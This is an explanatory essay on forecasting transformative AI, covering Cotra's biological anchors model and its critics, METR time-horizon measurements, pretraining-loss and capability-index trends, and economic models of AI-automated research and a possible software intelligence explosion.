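In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used computation to measure how far AI still had to go, and biology to estimate how much computation it would need. Her "biological anchors" report shaped the debate about AI timelines in the early 2020s, although she called its numbers "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing it.

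Cotra forecast when a "transformative model" would arrive, meaning a single trained AI system that would be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains, she treated computation as the main bottleneck and asked how much it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much. This focus was reasonable because researchers had proposed many of the successful deep learning methods decades earlier, but the methods only became competitive once computers were powerful enough.

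The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 of them.

### What biology might imply

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The lifetime anchor counts one brain's activity from birth to age 32, while the evolution anchor counts the activity of every animal brain since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that each did as much computation, on average, as a nematode worm.

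Three more anchors ask what it would take to train a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and might be months for learning to run a company. With 10^16 operations per second, 10^13 data points and a horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10^4 seconds), the product is 3 × 10^33 operations, within a factor of ten of Cotra's central figure for medium horizons.

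The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but the model has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each data point lasts years, because feedback in evolution comes from whole lives.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Powers of ten above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 9 |
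| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 10 |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11.5 |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 14 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 18 |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because engineered things are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the anchor implied a substantial chance that a system the size of AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

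### Turning a requirement into a date

Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In the model it is the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A transformative model becomes affordable when this product reaches the requirement. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Together these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, assumed the price of computation would level off after falling a millionfold, and set a ceiling on algorithmic gains for each anchor.

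The number of years needed to close a gap is the gap in powers of ten divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The measured rate in the next table comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which uses Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for later years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close 4 powers of ten | 8 powers | 12 powers |
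|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3.6-fold (expected for the early 2020s) | 7.2 | 14 | 22 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 3.9 | 7.8 | 12 |

The medium-horizon anchor shows roughly where Cotra's date came from. It is 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3's training computation. Growth of 3.6-fold a year for five years from 2020 would cover 2.8 of them. At 2.5-fold a year, the other 8.7 would take 22 more years, until 2047. The limits on growth and the more demanding anchors push the date back a little. In the full model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

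At 10.7-fold growth from 2020, the same anchor leads to 2031.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra revised the forecast in 2022, moving the median to about 2040 and raising the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important change was to the finishing line. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop AI that automated the rest. Coding also seemed learnable with short horizons. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, an error worth about two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth. (Her 2026 forecasts are earlier still.)

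The growth rates were a bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten breaks the measured 10.7-fold annual growth into 3.6-fold from more computation and 3.0-fold from better algorithms. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were fairly close, though she left out the increasing length of training runs. She expected algorithms to improve only about 1.3-fold a year, and this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

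Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was the ImageNet study mentioned earlier. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but nobody could yet test a transformative model. That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but even the unadjusted ImageNet rate is only 1.7-fold a year. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

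A blogger known as Nostalgebraist had warned that this seemingly complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and that little evidence supported the number for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for trends where it should have used probability distributions. Its anchors covered a wide range of computation requirements, but it allowed for little uncertainty about how quickly those requirements would be met, which helps explain why it was still overconfident.

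Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which added AI's own contribution to research, gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into that version in 2025, the median moved to 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of computation-based models generally fall in the 2030s.

The record so far provides little evidence about most of the anchors, so it doesn't show that they were right and only the growth rates were wrong. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor of 10^28 around 2025. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that anchor was probably too low. Effective compute won't reach the next anchor until about 2029.

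Astral Codex Ten argues that we can already rule out the shortest horizons, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. This seems to confuse the effective horizon, which is how much experience a model needs for each training signal, with the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Developers trained today's models largely on predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon, and the models can now complete work that takes people hours. If anything, this suggests that long training horizons matter less than Cotra feared.

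Faster growth in training computation also makes the choice of anchor less important. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by seven and a half years. At 10.7-fold a year, the same error moves it by less than three. But companies can't increase spending this quickly forever, and if growth slows before AI training reaches the anchor, the choice of anchor will matter a great deal again.

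### Measuring against human text instead

Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) tried to estimate how much training computation AI would need from language models' prediction errors rather than from the brain. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As training computation rises, its average error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Some error will always remain, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, called D, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to distinguish the model's writing from a person's. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 4.6/D tokens. That is 460 tokens if D is 0.01, and about 9,200, roughly the length of a scientific paper, if D is 0.0005.

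A forecaster chooses how long the model's text should pass for human writing, then uses the scaling law to find the computation required. If, for example, D is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.15, passing for ten times as long requires about five million times as much computation, which would take six and a half years to reach at the measured growth rate. Epoch treated such results as upper bounds, since an AI might do a scientist's job without imitating a scientist's writing so closely.

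This improves on a questionable comparison with the brain by using something researchers can measure. But the forecaster still has to guess what length of text is enough and extend the scaling law far beyond the data. The method also assumes that a model that can write convincingly like a scientist can do the science.

### Can a biological comparison bound the date?

The most hostile response to Cotra was Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. The first is set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI.

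Yudkowsky argued that when AGI arrives depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. An unknown algorithm may use computation so differently from a brain that comparing the two is no more useful than predicting the first AGI's electricity consumption from the brain's 20 watts. Combining several such comparisons with wide error bars doesn't help if none of them is relevant.

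Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, then researchers using 2006 methods and about 50 times as much computation should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He found this absurd, because very deep networks didn't work in 2006 however much computation researchers used. If algorithms instead improved 3.0-fold a year, the gain over those 15 years would have been about 14 million-fold. He had therefore questioned the input that turned out to be most wrong, although he concluded that no steady rate could describe such changes.

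Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Cotra never assumed AI would arrive by the route she modelled. (Karnofsky was one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned her report.) Once a developer can afford one method that would work, somebody may use that method or any cheaper one, so her estimate is a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra had written that her model probably overstated the chance of AI in the very near term, when data or regulation might cause delays, and understated it in the long term, when researchers would probably have found another path.

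The bound holds only if the compute-intensive method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something "not too far off" from that design was a strong contender. Karnofsky's view has held up better, since AI systems descended from GPT have gone far beyond GPT-4. But their developers also added new kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's narrower claim about the exact design.

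Yudkowsky did better on the date. He argued that either deep learning would succeed fairly soon or researchers would find something better well before 2050, so Cotra's median was too late in both cases. The first possibility now looks right. He also mocked the median for landing exactly 30 years ahead, as AI forecasts supposedly always do. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit this pattern only loosely, and that Moravec's date looked impressively close compared with the common view that AI was too remote to think about. Yudkowsky offered few dates of his own to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions his not entirely serious bet, at even odds, on 2030.

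The upper bound has held up so far, but Karnofsky also drew probabilities from the framework. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He said he would have little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50% by 2036. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts implies a probability above that limit. An argument that somebody will use either the method that needs the most computation or one that needs less can suggest a latest plausible date, but it gives no reason to rule out an early one. Karnofsky thought an early date was unlikely because every case he had heard for AI by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right, including enough computation, suitable training data and ways for AI to practise long tasks.

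## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Cotra's model needed a guess about how much computation transformative AI would take. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

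### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, under the same instructions, and a program scores the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a curve that predicts each AI's chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

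log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the AI's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is ½ the left side is zero, so

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

A hypothetical AI with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

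A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

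The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR also excludes long jobs that are really many short ones. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Seven months, then four

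METR's original paper, published in March 2025, gave horizons from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months. An exponential fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

The pace has since increased. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole record and 131 days for the period since 2023.

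The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes time horizons as growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It bases this prediction on the limits to scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can quickly multiply the computation they use for it while it is a small share of their total, but once it is a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total.

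In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A working month is about 167 hours, or 14 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about 3.8 doublings. AI would get there in about 27 months, in May 2028, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in about 15 months, in May 2027, if it doubles every four.

The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one month in October 2027 starting from the low end, or in July 2026 starting from the high end.

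These dates assume a constant doubling time. The next table compares that assumption with one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 12 hours and a first doubling of four months.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Months if each takes four | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 192 hours | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | over 6,000 working years | 80 | 35 |

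The paths separate only late. After four doublings, nobody could tell them apart with measurements as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, so a good exponential fit to past data gives little reason to rule out slight acceleration.

### A forecast overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40.

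The estimate for Opus 4.6, published the next month, was 12 hours, up from five for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the two models only two and a half months apart, which implies a doubling every two months. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in ten more months, and at four months per doubling it would reach 68. She now guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

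Cotra didn't take the 12-hour horizon literally. The test included only 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra found these results more convincing than the exact horizon, and they made her doubt that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

Forecasts from the same data have also been too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Those arguments relied on larger training runs producing a sudden jump, which didn't happen. Cotra's forecast had been too low because it used a six-year average when the recent pace was faster.

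METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an expanded test that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. The slowdown expected from reinforcement learning had not clearly arrived.

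### The record of prediction error

A second measure is pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models to support a proposal for shared limits on AI capability. This loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The published figure is log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so a perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among three equally likely words.

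OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, reports that log-perplexity on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

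Scaling laws make such a bend surprising. In the earlier example, avoidable error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.15. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, each year removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error, which is 30% of the original amount in the first year, 21% in the second and 15% in the third. The curve should therefore flatten even while effective compute grows at a steady rate. It would steepen only if effective compute grew faster or something outside the scaling law changed.

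The loss may be falling faster because AI is speeding up the research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas the loss could keep falling quickly if AI is producing the improvements. Less than a year of data after the bend isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

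The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspected an artefact in the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the score even if ability stays the same.

### How the measure shapes the curve

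The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses the models' results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as school tests are scored when pupils get different questions. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. However, unlike an hour of human work, a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

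The best models' scores on this index have risen at a steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

The same progress can appear as linear growth on the index and exponential growth in time horizon. In METR's formula, the horizon is 2^(α/β), where α is ability. If α rises by the same amount every year and β stays fixed, the horizon grows exponentially. Whether AI progress is "exponential" therefore depends as much on the chosen unit as on the AI.

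The measures also disagree about when progress sped up.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | around 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | down 0.022 a year | down 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the longest measured time horizon rose from four minutes to about five hours. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so tracking only the loss would have missed it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and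 149.

Even similar tests can show differently shaped trends. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it around the arrival of reasoning models in all but one. The exception was based on a coding test called WeirdML, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Developers had not been training their models for such conditions, which may be why progress on the test didn't speed up.

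An index that combines companies can hide when each one sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (late 2026) separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's pace of progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's report of a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. The separated index offers another explanation for that doubling, which is that Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. A forecaster who expects each company to speed up once will predict much less growth than one who expects the speed-ups to continue.

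### How good are the measurements?

METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks behind its trend and relied on an expert's judgement of their length. Cotra notes that this was more common for the long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because an error that makes all the tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with task length, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

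The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes humans with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes, so some of the apparent speed of progress since then probably came from crossing this range, but that can't explain the growth from five hours to 12.

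Saturation is a harder problem. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When an AI solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve change the estimate a lot. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

The tasks are also narrower and tidier than most work. A program must be able to check the answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test.

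Models do even worse on tasks from actual workplaces. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, although their ratings of the newest models rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

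*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the extrapolations, comparing them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from the Epoch index and METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

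The gap is evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, partly because an 80% success rate is hard to reach on tasks nobody has checked beforehand. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees hand over are impossible or badly specified, no AI can succeed 80% of the time.

### What horizon would be enough?

Forecasters need a threshold to turn even a perfectly known trend into a date, and they haven't agreed on one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses time horizons to forecast an Automated Coder, meaning AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but after seeing Opus 4.6 he cut the requirement to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that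 change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

Cotra suggests in a March essay that the requirement could be lower still. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month-long project, and teams nearly always divide projects that would take one person years. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign work while others carried it out, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it might work for many software projects, since AI agents can keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

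At the other extreme, a forecaster might wait for the horizon to become infinite, which happens after 40 months on the accelerating path in the table above. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks of the kind in the test. Suppose an AI has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, it fails 6.7% of one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 1,000 hours, it fails only seven in every 10,000, so going from there to an infinite horizon prevents just those seven failures, though the change looks enormous on the graph. Since METR designed its tasks for skilled people to finish, an AI could complete every one of them without being able to do anything that people can't.

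## Modelling AI that speeds up AI software research

Extending a trend assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. That assumption is weaker now that AI does part of the research behind each new AI system. Economists have long used an equation that relates research effort to technological progress, and several groups have adapted it to study whether this feedback would make AI progress speed up or slow down.

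Most of these models hold the stock of computer chips fixed and estimate what better software (algorithms, code and training data) could achieve alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas more and better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

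### From research effort to acceleration

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

A is software quality, which doubles when, for example, AI needs half as much computation to reach a given result. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures the gain from more labour. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (This is the equation behind Davidson's count of researcher-years, with φ written as 1 − β and an exponent added to the labour term.)

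Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as A rises, because they have already found the easy improvements. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means A rises in proportion to E^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Software quality doubles twice for each doubling of research labour if r = 2, and once for every two doublings if r = ½.

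Now suppose AI can do all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. At r = 2, doubling the AI research workforce improves software fourfold, which quadruples the workforce. At r = ½, the same doubling improves software by only 41%, which is too little to keep growth from slowing.

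The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described this contest in words in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a system's rate of improvement as "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. In the growth-rate equation, E^λ roughly corresponds to optimisation power and A^β to recalcitrance. The equation's advantage is that researchers can try to estimate its exponents.

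The model's weakest step is E = kA. This step is sound if better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, but better software can also make AI smarter. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could start with the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That many extra researchers would speed up progress at first even if r were below 1, but the pace would then fall.

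### How large is r?

The most widely used estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It compares growth in research labour, using the number of published papers as a proxy, with estimates of how fast software improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists them as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extended well below 1.

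The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the work in computer vision that largely inspired the "residual connections" used in language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved 3.0-fold. If computation gets two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r just under 1.

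Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged across the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so λ − β was 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

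The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with β set to 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the pace to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 129% | never |
| 1.07 | 95% | 7 years |
| 1.26 | 84% | 25 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.89 | 54% | 9 months |

The 17 months in this calculation start when AI can do all AI research, so the figure is a forecast of speed, not of a date. The calculation also treats feedback as continuous, although a new model can take months to train.

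Even the speed is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on λ − β as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say their data can't determine the two exponents separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. A tenfold increase in pace would take 23 months with the same r but λ = 1, and 32 months if both exponents were half as large as Chan and colleagues assume.

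The estimate of r could also be too high or too low. AI developers rapidly increased computation while they improved their software, and some improvements, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help far more at large scale than at small. Part of the measured software progress may therefore be due to the extra computation, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them would raise r.

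Software progress is unlikely to reach physical limits within those 17 months. Nine doublings improve software about 500-fold, whereas Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching effective limits.

### Ideas need experiments

The most serious objection to the simple model is that researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Suppose research effort is proportional to computation to the power ⅔ times labour to the power ⅓, with the exponents based on each input's share of OpenAI's research spending. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective returns to a third of r. Even the language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, so none of their estimates would support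 an explosion.

That result assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and computation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this as σ, the percentage by which companies increase computation per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments with careful thought well enough that r > 1 is still the condition for an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

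They estimated σ from the pay, headcount and computation of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first version of their model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. The second version, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

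These opposite estimates come from only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation in most cases, so they assumed that it was a third of training computation for every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computation differently.

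Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If a software improvement doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips can run, total research effort doubles and the penalty disappears.

Whether this reply is right depends on how large an experiment has to be. Better software steadily reduces the compute needed for a test at a fixed level of capability, so researchers can run more tests if they can learn enough at that level. But it doesn't increase the number of tests if each one has to use nearly as many chips as the largest current training run. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, but some small experiments reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues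 call the evidence mixed, and nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

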